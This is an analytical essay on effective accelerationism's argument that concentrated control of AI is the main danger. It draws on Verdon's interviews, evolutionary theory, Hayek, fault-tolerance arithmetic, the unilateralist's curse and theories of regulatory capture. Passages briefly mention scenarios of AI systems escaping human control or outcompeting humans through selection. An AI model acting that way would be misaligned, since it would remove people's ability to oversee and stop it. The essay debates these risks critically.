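# Centralized control as the real AI danger in effective accelerationist thought

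## What effective accelerationists say about who controls AI

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), is a movement that began on Twitter in 2022. Its members want technology, especially artificial intelligence, to develop as fast as markets and competition allow. They are best known for their dispute with AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI might cause large-scale harm and how to prevent it. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who co-founded the movement, dismisses stories of machines wiping out humanity as science fiction. But he thinks it would be a catastrophe if a handful of companies and the government held the only powerful AI systems and everyone else had to live with their decisions. He thinks laws made in the name of AI safety are a likely way for this to happen.

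### From a Twitter joke to venture capital

In May 2022 a pseudonymous Twitter user, Beff Jezos (a pun on Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon), announced effective accelerationism in a post that he later admitted was partly a joke. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, explains that the movement's name is a jab at effective altruism (EA), whose members try to work out how to do the most good. Many of them rank an AI catastrophe among the world's most pressing problems.

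The founders described how the movement began in a live audio conversation in early 2023, preserved as diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*. They had met in Twitter audio rooms at three or four in the morning, with five or ten other people listening, and bonded over making fun of effective altruists, AI safety and what Jezos called the "hallmonitor complex", meaning people who want to control how others live. A friend with the username Zesty came up with the name. Bayeslord, the other main founder, who is still pseudonymous, also had a more serious motive. He had read a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, and thought it recommended a world government with a global system of surveillance. (Bostrom claims that if some future invention lets small groups destroy civilization, only measures of that kind might stop them.) Bayeslord also saw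 people like Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist donor, gaining political influence, and the combination frightened him.

He dated those worries to January 2022, well before ChatGPT made AI regulation a mainstream political subject. This is a founder's recollection from a year later, but the movement's early writings are consistent with it. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, published that July, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) argued from thermodynamics and evolutionary theory that markets adapt better than top-down control does, and they opposed the "anti-AGI factions of EA". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most intellectual work. The movement's hostility to central control is therefore older than the AI laws it now fights.

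The wider technology industry noticed e/acc in 2023. That March the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause work for at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In May the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement naming extinction as a risk from AI. Many technologists found it odd that the people building AI were asking for limits on it. The New Atlantis reports that some suspected the big laboratories of seeking regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the industry they are meant to restrain.

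Investors had begun to take an interest by early 2023, when Marc Andreessen, who runs the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) with Ben Horowitz, joined the movement's founders for the conversation. He told them he wasn't sure he was "a full effective accelerationist". He wanted acceleration mostly for economic reasons, because he thought the West had stagnated since the 1970s and that slow growth had turned politics into a fight over a fixed pie. Later that year he and Garry Tan, the head of the startup incubator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in their Twitter profiles. In November hundreds of people packed a San Francisco nightclub for the movement's party, a few hours after OpenAI had held an event for developers nearby. Roose wrote in *The Automation Race* that they were there for "a looser, less corporate vision of the AI future".

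In December 2023 *Forbes* revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a former quantum computing engineer at Google. He had left to start Extropic, which designs a new kind of chip for AI. According to Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024), Extropic had about $14 million in seed funding and wants AGI to arrive quickly and stay beyond the control of any single corporation or government. Verdon therefore has a financial interest as well as a principled one in many parties building AI on many kinds of hardware.

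### What there is to control

A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers, called *weights* or *parameters*. During training, a program runs huge amounts of text or other data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the numbers until the outputs improve. Training or running a model takes computing power, or *compute*. Engineers measure training compute by counting individual arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The most capable general models at any given time are called *frontier models*. Few companies can train one because it requires tens of thousands of specialised chips.

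Who controls a model depends a great deal on whether its developer publishes the file containing its weights. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on servers they control. Customers send requests to the company, which can monitor or refuse them, raise the price, or cut customers off. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes the weights. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model, train it further or remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it.

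Strictly, *open-source AI* means that the developer releases the model's weights, its code, and enough about the training data for somebody else to rebuild it. In arguments about regulation, people use the phrase loosely, mostly for models that are only open-weight. This can mislead, because someone who downloads a set of weights can use and alter that model but doesn't get the data or the compute to build the next one.

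### The cartel, and four proposals to prevent catastrophe

Verdon made his case at greatest length in a December 2023 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*. When Fridman asked him for the probability that AI kills all or most humans, Verdon declined to give one because he thinks the future is too chaotic to calculate it. He said that one of the biggest existential risks was the concentration of AI power in very few hands, especially a mixture of government and the companies that control the flow of information. He ranked this above a machine takeover because many people in history have done horrible things once they had too much power, whereas he thinks fears of hostile machines come from films.

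The record of tyranny is real evidence, and it ought to worry anyone. But the lack of precedents for an AI takeover is little evidence of how likely one is, because a technology that doesn't exist yet has no record of disasters, whether or not it will cause any. Verdon's appeal to chaos also weakens the case for his own ranking. If nobody can estimate the odds of futures like these, it's hard to see how he can be confident about which is more likely.

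Earlier in the interview, Fridman had read him four proposals from a paper that Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other AI researchers published that autumn.

Verdon rejected one of the researchers' proposals, that governments and companies put a third of their AI research budgets into safety. He called the figure arbitrary and said that organizations would spend whatever it took to make their products reliable enough to sell.

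He partly agreed about independent auditors. He thought auditing firms would "naturally pop up" because buyers want proof that a model is reliable and need a third party to run the benchmarks. But the researchers had asked for auditors to have access to the laboratories themselves, and a firm that depends on voluntary business sees only what the laboratory agrees to show it.

Verdon had endorsed his own version of liability before Fridman got to the list. The researchers would hold technology companies liable for foreseeable and preventable harms from their systems, while Verdon would hold whoever *deploys* a system liable for what it does. If a company runs its own model, both rules apply to that company. They differ when a company publishes a model's weights and someone else builds a harmful product on them, since Verdon's rule would hold that person liable instead of the company. He didn't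 discuss that case, but it may be the most important one for open models.

Verdon did not directly answer the remaining proposal, that companies must adopt safety measures if they find dangerous capabilities in their models. He objected instead to the "weird sort of correlated interest" he saw between the biggest AI companies and the government. He warned that if the two got too close, they could form a "government backed AI cartel" with absolute power over a public that had no AI of its own. In his view, having decent people in charge would be no protection, because a structure with that much power attracts people who want to capture it.

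Verdon's alternative relies on liability and self-interest. A business that puts AI into a product has to pay for the damage the product does, so it looks for models that do what they are supposed to. Developers of unreliable models lose customers, and over time the market selects for AI that is safe in the sense of being reliable. He thinks this would produce safe AI much faster than regulations "written by the incumbents", the companies already at the top of the market.

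This is plausible for ordinary defects, and much of product safety works this way. Fridman objected that buyers often lack information and that some people act in bad faith. Verdon replied that this is why society needs free speech and a free flow of information. His reply addresses the lack of information but not the buyer who wants a model to do harm, and who would prefer one that obeys reliably. Liability also cannot deter much when the damage would exceed everything the company owns, as it would in the disasters that Bengio and Hinton had in mind.

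### The argument in seven steps

Verdon has never laid the argument out formally, at least not in these interviews and notes. Pieced together from what he and his allies say, it runs like this:

1. The worst outcome that AI could realistically bring is central control of it by a few companies and the state.
2. Safety rules favour incumbents, who can afford to comply and who help to write the rules.
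3. Incumbents and the state then come to depend on each other, and their interests merge.
4. Without such rules, competition keeps power over AI spread among many parties.
5. Open models keep the capabilities of everyone else close to those of the leaders.
6. Wide access to AI is safer than restricted access.
7. Safety regulation therefore increases the danger from AI.

Verdon accepts some role for the state, since he wants courts to hold deployers liable. He objects to rules about who may train, own or publish a model. The only such rule he brought up with Fridman was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which he described as a step towards government control of open-source models and a register of everybody's chips. He exaggerated. The order required developers to report on models above a very high level of training compute, required owners of very large computing clusters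 to report those too, and asked officials to study open weights. Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

The case against safety rules depends heavily on the claim about competition (4). If AI power concentrates anyway because frontier models cost so much to train, blocking safety rules doesn't prevent the cartel, or at least its corporate half, and the sensible question becomes which rules would make things better or worse. In 2023, Verdon cited OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and the French company Mistral as proof that rivals keep appearing. In the same interview he conceded that AI currently tends towards centralization, because compute and data are concentrated in few places, and he called the hardware supply chain a point of failure. Nvidia dominates AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that TSMC needs. Verdon expects a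 correction over time, partly through new hardware such as his own company's, but nobody can check that engineering forecast yet.

In the meantime, he sees open models as a safeguard. He told Fridman that if they trail "not too far behind" the leading companies, no leader can gain enough of an edge to dominate the market. He is confident partly because he expects AI to improve exponentially with no sudden leap, so a lead of some months would stay about that long. This is much less reassuring to anyone who thinks AI might soon speed up its own development, because a short lead could then quickly grow into a long one.

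In 2023, effective accelerationists gave the least argument for the claim that wide access is safer (6). Verdon said that hackers who tinker with open models today may later make discoveries that help AI safety, and that general access prevents a "neural tyranny" of the few who control AI over everyone else. Both points describe benefits of access without weighing them against what a malicious user could do with it. Someone could accept nearly all the other claims on the list, including that a cartel of laboratories and officials would be dreadful and that clumsy rules make one more likely, and still think it worse for every terrorist group to have a model that can help design a pathogen.

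He still objects to the state and the AI laboratories growing together, but his argument is now much broader than his 2023 attacks on American regulators. In an interview on the podcast Manifold, from around June 2026 judging by its references to recent events, he said that the greatest danger is a huge gap in AI capabilities between two parties, because the stronger could predict the weaker well enough to dominate it. He applied this to countries as well as companies. If each state merges with its laboratories and ends up with a single all-powerful AI, he expects those systems to compete and perhaps start large wars. He also admitted that open source is "not perfect" as a way to spread AI power.

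Verdon has said that he overstates on purpose, so these claims may not all be meant literally. He told Fridman that the right balance between centralization and decentralization lies somewhere in the middle, and that e/acc pushes hard on one side because the other side had taken over Silicon Valley. He also said he would probably support AI safety work if nobody were doing it. Bayeslord has publicly praised work on making AI reliable. Both object to using safety as a justification for control, which Verdon called "the perfect cover" for centralizing power, though he added that he wasn't accusing anyone of corruption yet.

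### Who holds which parts of it

The label "e/acc" properly belongs to the people who have adopted it, namely Verdon, bayeslord, their followers, and the investors who put it in their profiles. Much commentary applies it to anyone who is optimistic about AI and dislikes regulation, which groups together people who agree on some of the seven steps and little else.

Andreessen is among the latter. In *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen*, a conversation his firm posted in August 2025, Andreessen and Ellis (2025) were still discussing the movement's roots in thermodynamics. The firm's lobbying, which he and Horowitz direct, does not rely on thermodynamics. It is called "Little Tech", meaning startups as opposed to the giants. Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, told Lawfare that the aim is a level playing field on which small companies can compete, without special favours or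 handouts. The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech* presents the firm as worried that regulatory capture would further entrench the big incumbents, which is almost word for word the second step of the argument. Perault and McCune (2025), in *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, propose that the law should regulate harmful uses of AI and leave the development of models alone. This comes close to Verdon's rule that the deployer pays. It also suits a firm that makes its money by investing in startups, so the argument should be checked carefully, though the firm's interest is no reason to think it false.

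Some of the same language has reached the White House. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency when he appeared with Andreessen and Horowitz in November 2025. a16z's episode summary, *David Sacks* (2025), says the three expose a "regulatory capture playbook" that certain AI companies are pushing, and calls open source America's secret weapon in a global race. So Sacks shares effective accelerationists' suspicion of incumbents and enthusiasm for open models. But he is an awkward ally for them, because he spoke as a government official who wanted his country to win a race, and what they fear most is an alliance of government and AI companies.

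Criticism also comes from people who share the fear of concentrated power. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, debated Verdon in March 2026. According to the summary of a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, Buterin's side calls for more care in AI development to avoid concentrated power and loss of control. His proposal, defensive acceleration or d/acc, would speed up some technologies ahead of others.

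Some researchers who defend open science reached several of the same conclusions from different premises. Jeremy Howard co-founded fast.ai, which teaches people to build AI systems for free. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist at Stanford, co-founded the Google Brain research team, and Yann LeCun was for years the chief AI scientist at Meta. In 2023 all three warned publicly that strict licensing or control of AI models would leave the technology in the hands of a few companies, and Ng and LeCun accused large AI companies of stoking fears of extinction to that end. All three were defending the ordinary practice of their field, in which researchers publish their work and others test it and build on it. Ng and LeCun both accept regulation of what people use AI for. The three researchers' argument doesn't depend on Verdon's physics or his hope that intelligence will one day leave biology behind,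 so rejecting e/acc as a philosophy doesn't refute it.

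## The argument that centralized control is fragile

Effective accelerationists worry about who would run a central authority over AI, but they also think central control works badly and breaks easily whoever is in charge. Beff Jezos and bayeslord sketched this theory in their July 2022 notes, and Verdon added an analogy from quantum computing on the Lex Fridman Podcast. They argue that a society adapts by trying many things at once, that planners cannot know enough to steer it, and that a whole hierarchy goes wrong when somebody corrupts the few people at the top.

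### Variety and Fisher's theorem

In the notes, Jezos and bayeslord base their case for competition on what the British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher called the fundamental theorem of natural selection, published in 1930. They take it to mean that a population's average fitness changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness, which measures how widely its members differ. They treat companies and states as "meta-organisms" that obey the same law. On this view, regulators slow the adaptation of the whole civilization if they make companies more alike.

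A simple version of the mathematics appears in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (2021). Suppose a population contains several types. Type *i* makes up a share *p*ᵢ of the population and grows at a rate *f*ᵢ, so the average growth rate is *F* = Σ *p*ᵢ*f*ᵢ. Types that grow faster than average gain share, and the average changes over time like this:

d*F*/d*t* = Var(*f*) + Σ *p*ᵢ (d*f*ᵢ/d*t*)

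The variance measures how much the average rises because fast growers gain share. The sum after it covers changes in the growth rates themselves, for example when the climate gets worse. Fisher's theorem concerns only the variance term.

If half of a population grows at a fixed 2% a year and the other half at a fixed 4%, the average growth rate starts at 3% and at first rises by 0.01 percentage points a year. If the halves grow by 0% and 6% instead, the average starts at the same 3% but rises nine times as fast. So variety does speed up adaptation, as the notes claim. But selection also shrinks variety towards zero as the fast growers take over, and the improvement stops unless new types arrive. A market likewise needs a supply of new companies, and competition among the existing ones doesn't guarantee it.

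Biologists now state the theorem narrowly. *The causal meaning of Fisher's average effect* (2013) gives a version in which the increase in mean fitness that comes solely from natural selection making some gene variants more common equals the *additive genetic variance* in fitness. This is the part of the variation that comes from adding up the separate effects of genes, ignoring effects that depend on particular combinations. The equality holds when fitness is measured as a growth rate. *Cumulants, Moments and Selection* (2025) shows that if fitness means the number of offspring per generation, the increase equals the variance divided by mean fitness.

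For about forty years, nearly everyone read Fisher's theorem as a forecast of a population's long-run fitness. According to *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem* (2011), commentators needed many assumptions to support that reading, including random mating, a large population, genes whose effects add up, and fitness that doesn't depend on how common a type is or how crowded the population is. Several analyses found conditions under which mean fitness falls. George Price in 1972 and Warren Ewens in 1989 then showed that Fisher had never meant to make such a forecast.

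Fisher himself expected much of the gain to disappear. *Host–parasite coevolution* quotes a passage in which he wrote that a species' surroundings get worse largely because the organisms around it are evolving too, and that this tends to keep the general level of adaptation nearly constant. Grafen (2020) points out in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* that Fisher had put the theorem inside a larger model, with extra terms for a deteriorating environment and for crowding.

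*The purpose of adaptation* describes a population in which each individual does better by behaving selfishly. Selection favours the most selfish, which directly raises average fitness. But everyone then has more selfish neighbours, and average fitness ends up lower than it was a generation earlier. The same could happen to AI laboratories. If each can win customers by shortening its safety tests, competition favours those that test least, and the whole industry becomes more dangerous. This could happen even with plenty of variance, and the theorem would still be true.

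The comparison with economics has some merit, since *Causal attribution by the chain rule* treats natural selection, learning and economics with the same mathematics.

The result there also isolates the effect of selection by holding the context constant, but a race between laboratories would change the context.

Fitness is also different from welfare. A virus can be very fit, and a company can grow by selling something that harms its customers or their neighbours. Fridman raised a similar worry with Verdon, citing the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argues that natural selection favours AIs over humans and could lead to human extinction. Verdon replied that people do the selecting, because they pay to run only the AIs that are useful to them, much as their ancestors turned wolves into dogs. This is a fair answer as long as people decide which systems run, but it doesn't cover a future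 in which AI systems run most companies and make most purchases.

Verdon may care less about the gap between fitness and welfare than most people do. He told Fridman that e/acc measures the progress of civilization in physical energy because he thinks measures of how people feel are too easy to game. Someone who accepts that measure will naturally treat growth as success, but anyone who wants AI to be safe for people needs a further argument that growth and safety go together.

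A more modest claim holds without relying on Fisher. When nobody knows which approach is best, it makes sense to try several and copy the ones that work. But this only helps if people can tell which approaches worked and can survive the failures.

### What planners cannot know

According to the notes, officials use crude models to predict what their rules will do, but society is a chaotic system in which small differences can grow into large ones. Officials also see only part of society, and information degrades as it travels up the hierarchy. Jezos and bayeslord add that total surveillance wouldn't solve the problem, because any model simple enough for a human to understand would leave out too much.

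The classic argument about the limits of planning comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. As The New Atlantis' *The New Control Society* explains, Hayek thought planners faced a more basic problem than calculating what an economy should produce. Some socialist economists believed better mathematics would make that calculation possible. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, pointed out that much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances, such as an idle machine or a half-empty ship. This knowledge is scattered among many people and soon goes out of date, and officials lose it when they compile statistics.

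Prices let people coordinate. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it. They don't need to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal. Tens of thousands of people adjust in the right direction without anyone giving an order.

A strong argument against letting a central body decide what people may use AI for is that no ministry knows which tasks a particular clinic or workshop could usefully hand over to a model. Verdon doubts that AI would solve this problem. He told Fridman that even an AI chief executive would struggle to combine the reports of 10,000 employees, predict what the company would do and then control it. He accepts hierarchy but prefers each level to make its own local decisions.

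However, Hayek conceded that well-chosen experts may have the best command of *scientific* knowledge, though somebody still has to choose them. Whether a model could help a person make a dangerous virus is largely a scientific question. A few specialists with access to the model are more likely to answer it correctly than thousands of customers who would never try to. The model's price won't reflect the danger either, because neither the buyer nor the seller expects to pay for the damage from an epidemic.

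Hayek was also attacking the direction of an entire economy by a single plan, which is much more ambitious than a safety rule. A law that requires developers to test for a few dangerous capabilities leaves nearly every other decision to them. Chaos does not make all control hopeless either. A thermostat keeps a room warm without forecasting the weather, and a regulator can similarly set a limit, watch what happens and revise it. But regulators revise limits slowly, which is a serious weakness when the technology changes every few months.

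Hayek's work supports the accelerationists more clearly on the danger of a cartel. He described monopoly as a halfway house between competition and central planning. A company that alone decided what AI everyone else could have would lack the same knowledge that a central planner lacks, whether it owed its position to regulation or to the cost of chips.

### Corruption at the top

According to the notes, top-down control also cannot tolerate the corruption of "root nodes", the people or bodies at the top on whom everyone else depends. Verdon explained the idea to Fridman by analogy with quantum computing, his old field. Heat or cosmic radiation can flip a quantum computer's bits. Engineers protect against this with *quantum error correction*, which spreads each piece of information over many physical bits so that a fault in one place cannot destroy it. Verdon said people are unreliable too,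 because they "can get corrupted, they can get bought out". If a few people control everything, an enemy needs to corrupt only those few.

Verdon's example was OpenAI, whose board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, a few weeks before the interview. Altman returned within days. Verdon thought a couple of board members had held enough power to bring down the company.

Some made-up numbers help to test the analogy. Suppose one controller decides how a society uses powerful AI, and has a probability of 0.1 of failing through corruption or bad judgment. Now replace it with five controllers who each have the same probability of failing, independently of one another, and who decide by majority. The system fails only if at least three of them do:

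10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009

The system has become more than ten times as reliable, although no individual controller has improved. The same reasoning often applies to tyranny. A would-be dictator who controls one of five equally powerful AI systems still has to overcome the other four, whereas one who captures the only system has already won. Separate systems can also check one another's errors of judgment, as long as they don't copy them.

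The benefit depends on how reliable the controllers are. If each fails with probability 0.6, a majority of the five fails with probability 0.68, which is worse than relying on one controller. Verdon described a similar threshold in quantum computing, where adding poor-quality bits introduces more errors than error correction removes.

The example also assumes that a monopolist is as likely to fail as each of the five laboratories, so the arithmetic can't settle whether a monopolist would be more or less likely to fail. Verdon would expect the monopolist to be worse, given the people he thinks such power attracts. A safety advocate could reply that one closely supervised laboratory might take more care than five racing each other.

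A deeper problem with the comparison is that rival AI companies have no agreement about what a society should correct, whereas engineers have defined what counts as an error in a quantum computer, and a decoder detects and corrects it. Redundancy also protects whatever a system is doing, whether good or bad. Verdon wants "fault tolerant progress", which no local failure can halt, but that fault tolerance would also make it harder for people to stop progress that was leading somewhere terrible. A board's power to dismiss a chief executive can likewise be a weak point or a safeguard, depending on whether the board's judgment is right.

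### When one failure is enough

Some disasters can happen without a majority of controllers failing. Suppose any one of the five controllers could release something catastrophic that the other four couldn't undo. The probability that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41, roughly four times the risk with a single controller. To bring the total back down to 0.1, each of the five would need a failure probability of about 0.02. With a thousand controllers, each would need a failure probability of about 0.0001.

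Decentralization therefore protects people against tyranny and errors that need a majority, but exposes them more to anything that one party can do alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that this exposure grows even if everybody means well. In their model, *N* agents each estimate, with some random error, the value of an initiative that would affect all of them, and each goes ahead if its estimate is positive. If the initiative is harmful and each agent has a probability *p* of mistaking it for a good idea, the probability that at least one of them goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

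For instance, suppose the true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Each agent then has a 16% chance of approving the initiative by mistake. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 58% with five agents and about 97% with twenty. The most optimistic agent decides for everyone, much as the bidder who most overestimates an object's value tends to win the auction.

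One of the paper's historical cases is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia, which many people could have done in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting, thinking they could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. The decision to publish a powerful model's weights is similar. If ten laboratories have equally dangerous models and nine keep the weights private, the tenth can still make the capability public permanently.

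Bostrom and colleagues relate the curse to Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting. If the members of a group are more likely to be right than wrong and make independent mistakes, the group's collective judgment becomes more reliable as the group grows, but its highest individual estimate becomes less reliable. A larger group is therefore an advantage when its members act on the majority view, but a danger when any one of them can act alone.

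To reduce the risk without putting one party in charge, Bostrom and colleagues propose that people who could act alone hold a vote and respect the result, or defer to laws and institutions that bind them all. If they can't coordinate, each can demand stronger evidence before acting. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. Scientists settled on guidelines the following year at a conference at Asilomar in California. But national laws may not be enough, because the country most optimistic about a technology can still permit it.

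Effective accelerationists can find support in the same paper. The curse works in reverse when any one party can *block* an initiative, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can with its veto. If a new model needed approval from five agencies, the most pessimistic one would decide, and too many good models would never be released. The authors also admit that a lot of progress has come from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. They answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies discouraged independent thought so strongly that a bias towards acting alone may have been a useful correction. That discouragement seems largely absent from the AI industry, which rewards whoever releases first.

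All these calculations assume that failures are independent, which is doubtful for AI. Many companies build products on the same base model, so a flaw in it can appear in all of them at once. Suppose each of the five controllers still fails with probability 0.1, but half of that probability comes from a shared flaw that makes all five fail together. The probabilities of disaster become:

| Arrangement | If a majority must fail | If one failure is enough |
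|---|---|---|
| One controller | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Five independent controllers | 0.009 | 0.41 |
| Five controllers with a partly shared risk | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Five controllers that always fail together | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A shared flaw removes most of the protection against disasters that require a majority of systems to fail. It makes disasters that a single failure can cause somewhat less likely, because failures that would have happened separately now happen together, but the risk is still well above that from a single controller. Verdon's argument depends on how many systems can fail *independently*, and counting companies can greatly overstate that number.

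Decentralization does not reliably produce variety. The New Atlantis describes cars, coffee shops and basketball tactics growing more alike while the old gatekeepers of taste lose power. These examples are mostly about culture, so they are weak evidence about AI, but they suggest that many decision-makers can still make similar decisions.

### Rival AIs as a check

Accelerationists answer that no AI acts alone. Verdon told Fridman that developers should remain in "adversarial equilibrium", each pursuing its own interests and keeping the others in check. If one system starts doing serious harm, rivals of similar ability can detect and stop it. On this view, one failure is never enough to cause a disaster, so the calculation for disasters that need only one failure doesn't apply to AI.

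In the example with five independent controllers, the rivals would need to stop about 79% of failures just to match the risk of a single unchecked controller. With a thousand controllers, they would need to stop about 99.9%. There would also be more defenders, which might help, but only if they can act in time and if defence is feasible at all.

Some people fear that an AI of human ability would soon learn to assemble tiny machines out of atoms and escape all control. Verdon, who spent nearly a decade applying AI to the engineering of matter, says this is much harder than they think. An AI would need many observations, either from nature or from accurate, computationally demanding simulations, and there are physical limits on how efficiently it can get them. This is a good reason to doubt a sudden leap in physical technology. It is less reassuring about attacks that use existing knowledge,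 since a person who copies a known pathogen or exploits a known software flaw can skip most of the experiments.

The argument also requires that a defender as capable as the attacker can protect itself. An attacker may need only one hole, while the defender has to close all of them. The balance probably differs from field to field. A rival AI might repair vulnerable software within hours, but if it designed a vaccine just as quickly, people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute it. The threat of retaliation can restrain a company or a government with something to lose, but not an attacker whom nobody can identify or who doesn't mind dying.

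Rivals also need a motive to step in. A company has an obvious motive when a competitor's system attacks its own, but much less reason to spend money when a stranger uses a competitor's model to attack the public. People usually expect a government to deal with that kind of threat.

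## How regulation can protect the largest companies

Effective accelerationists don't trust governments to provide that protection, because they think safety rules mostly shield the largest companies. Economists made the same complaint about airlines, banks and trucking more than fifty years ago, and they explained fairly precisely when a rule helps the companies that must follow it.

### Why an industry might want rules

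George Stigler (1971), an economist at the University of Chicago, claimed in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries usually acquire the regulation they live under, and that it works mainly for their benefit. His argument started from the state's power to force people to do things, which even the largest company lacks. An industry can try to use that power to get subsidies, limits on new competitors, measures against substitute products (butter producers wanted to suppress margarine), or fixed prices.

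Subsidies attract newcomers who take a share of the money, so Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to try to control entry instead. In his day, quotas on imported oil cost American consumers at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. He reckoned the oil industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash if it could have kept new refiners from sharing it.

He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let in a single new long-distance carrier since its creation in 1938. The federal agency that insures bank deposits had used its power over new banks to cut the rate of entry by 60%. Regulators received more than 5,000 applications a year for certificates to run interstate trucks, yet the number of licensed carriers kept falling while the freight they hauled grew enormously.

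An industry can also use rules against a rival industry. In the early 1930s, when railways were losing business to trucks, Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to 7,000 pounds of cargo if they served two or more railway stations and so competed with the trains. Trucks that served only one station could carry 14,000 pounds. Stigler compared weight limits in all 48 states. States allowed heavier four-wheel trucks where farmers owned more trucks, where the average rail journey was longer (so trucks threatened the railways less), and where the roads were better. These three factors explained about half of the variation between states. Road quality is a public-interest reason for a weight limit, so the railways' interests were only part of the explanation.

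Voters put up with such arrangements because each of them loses so little. The oil quotas cost each American about $25 a year, too little to justify campaigning against them, while refiners had good reason to hire lobbyists. Stigler thought voters would have rejected the quotas in a direct and informed vote, but it isn't practical to hold a referendum on every rule.

People now cite Stigler's article as the classic statement of "regulatory capture", but Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that his article did not contain the phrase. A ProMarket reassessment fifty years later lists five weaknesses in the article, the first being that Stigler "overclaims". He did allow for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, but he treated them as rare.

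Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's theory, thought that no single interest group gets everything it wants, because regulators have to balance several political demands and so serve the public at least in part. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he also noted that a rule can improve health or safety and still weaken competition. Proving to the US Food and Drug Administration that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and a large company can afford this much more easily than a small one. People who want drug testing can accept this and still think that safer drugs are worth some loss of competition.

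### Bootleggers and Baptists

*Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) is the best-known account of how public-spirited rules come to serve private interests. In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a federal body, where he reviewed proposed regulations and tried to get rid of some of them. He recalled that he had expected to teach regulators some economics, but many of them already knew it, and some people in the affected industries were afraid that he would succeed in removing costly rules.

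Yandle explained this with laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the laws because they disapproved of drinking, which gave the laws a respectable public justification. Bootleggers supported them because they could sell illegal alcohol while the legal shops were shut. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle (1999) added that bootleggers help pay for the politics out of their expected profits, and that a lasting rule of this kind needs both groups.

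The two groups care about different parts of a law. Baptists might support a ban on *drinking* on Sundays, but bootleggers never would, because they want less competition and plenty of customers. Yandle therefore looked for signs of bootleggers' influence in a law's details. One sign is a rule that requires a particular technology instead of setting a target and letting companies find the cheapest way to meet it. Another is a "grandfather clause", which exempts existing businesses or products and puts the full burden on new ones.

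His best example is the Clean Air Act of 1977, which made every new coal-fired power station install scrubbers, expensive equipment that removes sulphur from smoke, even if it burned low-sulphur coal. Mining interests in the eastern United States, where the coal was dirtier, were delighted because power companies now had less reason to buy cleaner coal from the west. Most environmental groups celebrated too.

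Marc Andreessen applied the theory of Baptists and bootleggers to AI in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. His Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity. His bootleggers, whom he didn't name, are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" and shielded them from startups and open source. Fortune (2023) reported that he later expanded on the comparison with Prohibition on a podcast that his firm sponsors.

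Andreessen is more pessimistic than Yandle. In his a16z essay, he claims that bootleggers tend to win and that Baptists give them cover even when the Baptists are right. His evidence is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. He writes that reformers wanted to break up the "too big to fail" banks, but that the big banks took over the reform and are now much larger.

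Peltzman offers some support for this, since he thought Dodd-Frank's costly rules had driven many small banks out of business. But the number of American banks had been falling since the 1980s, and several of the giants grew by buying failing rivals during the crisis, before Dodd-Frank became law. Their size today therefore doesn't show how much the law helped them grow, or whether it made banks safer, which is what the Baptists in this story cared about most.

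Andreessen also stretches the word "bootlegger" to cover people who earn a salary or receive grants for work on AI risk. Yandle's bootleggers profit because a rule restricts their competitors. A grant-funded university researcher has no competitors in the AI market, though she may have a reason to keep the danger in the news. That is a reason to check her claims, just as Andreessen's investments are a reason to check his.

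### What a rule costs a rival

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) shows that a company can benefit from a rule that costs it money if the rule also raises its rivals' costs. A company that tries to drive out competitors by selling below cost loses money first and can only hope to recover it later. If it raises their costs instead, they soon produce less, and it can raise its price or market share at once, whether or not any of them goes out of business. A compulsory product standard can shut out rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

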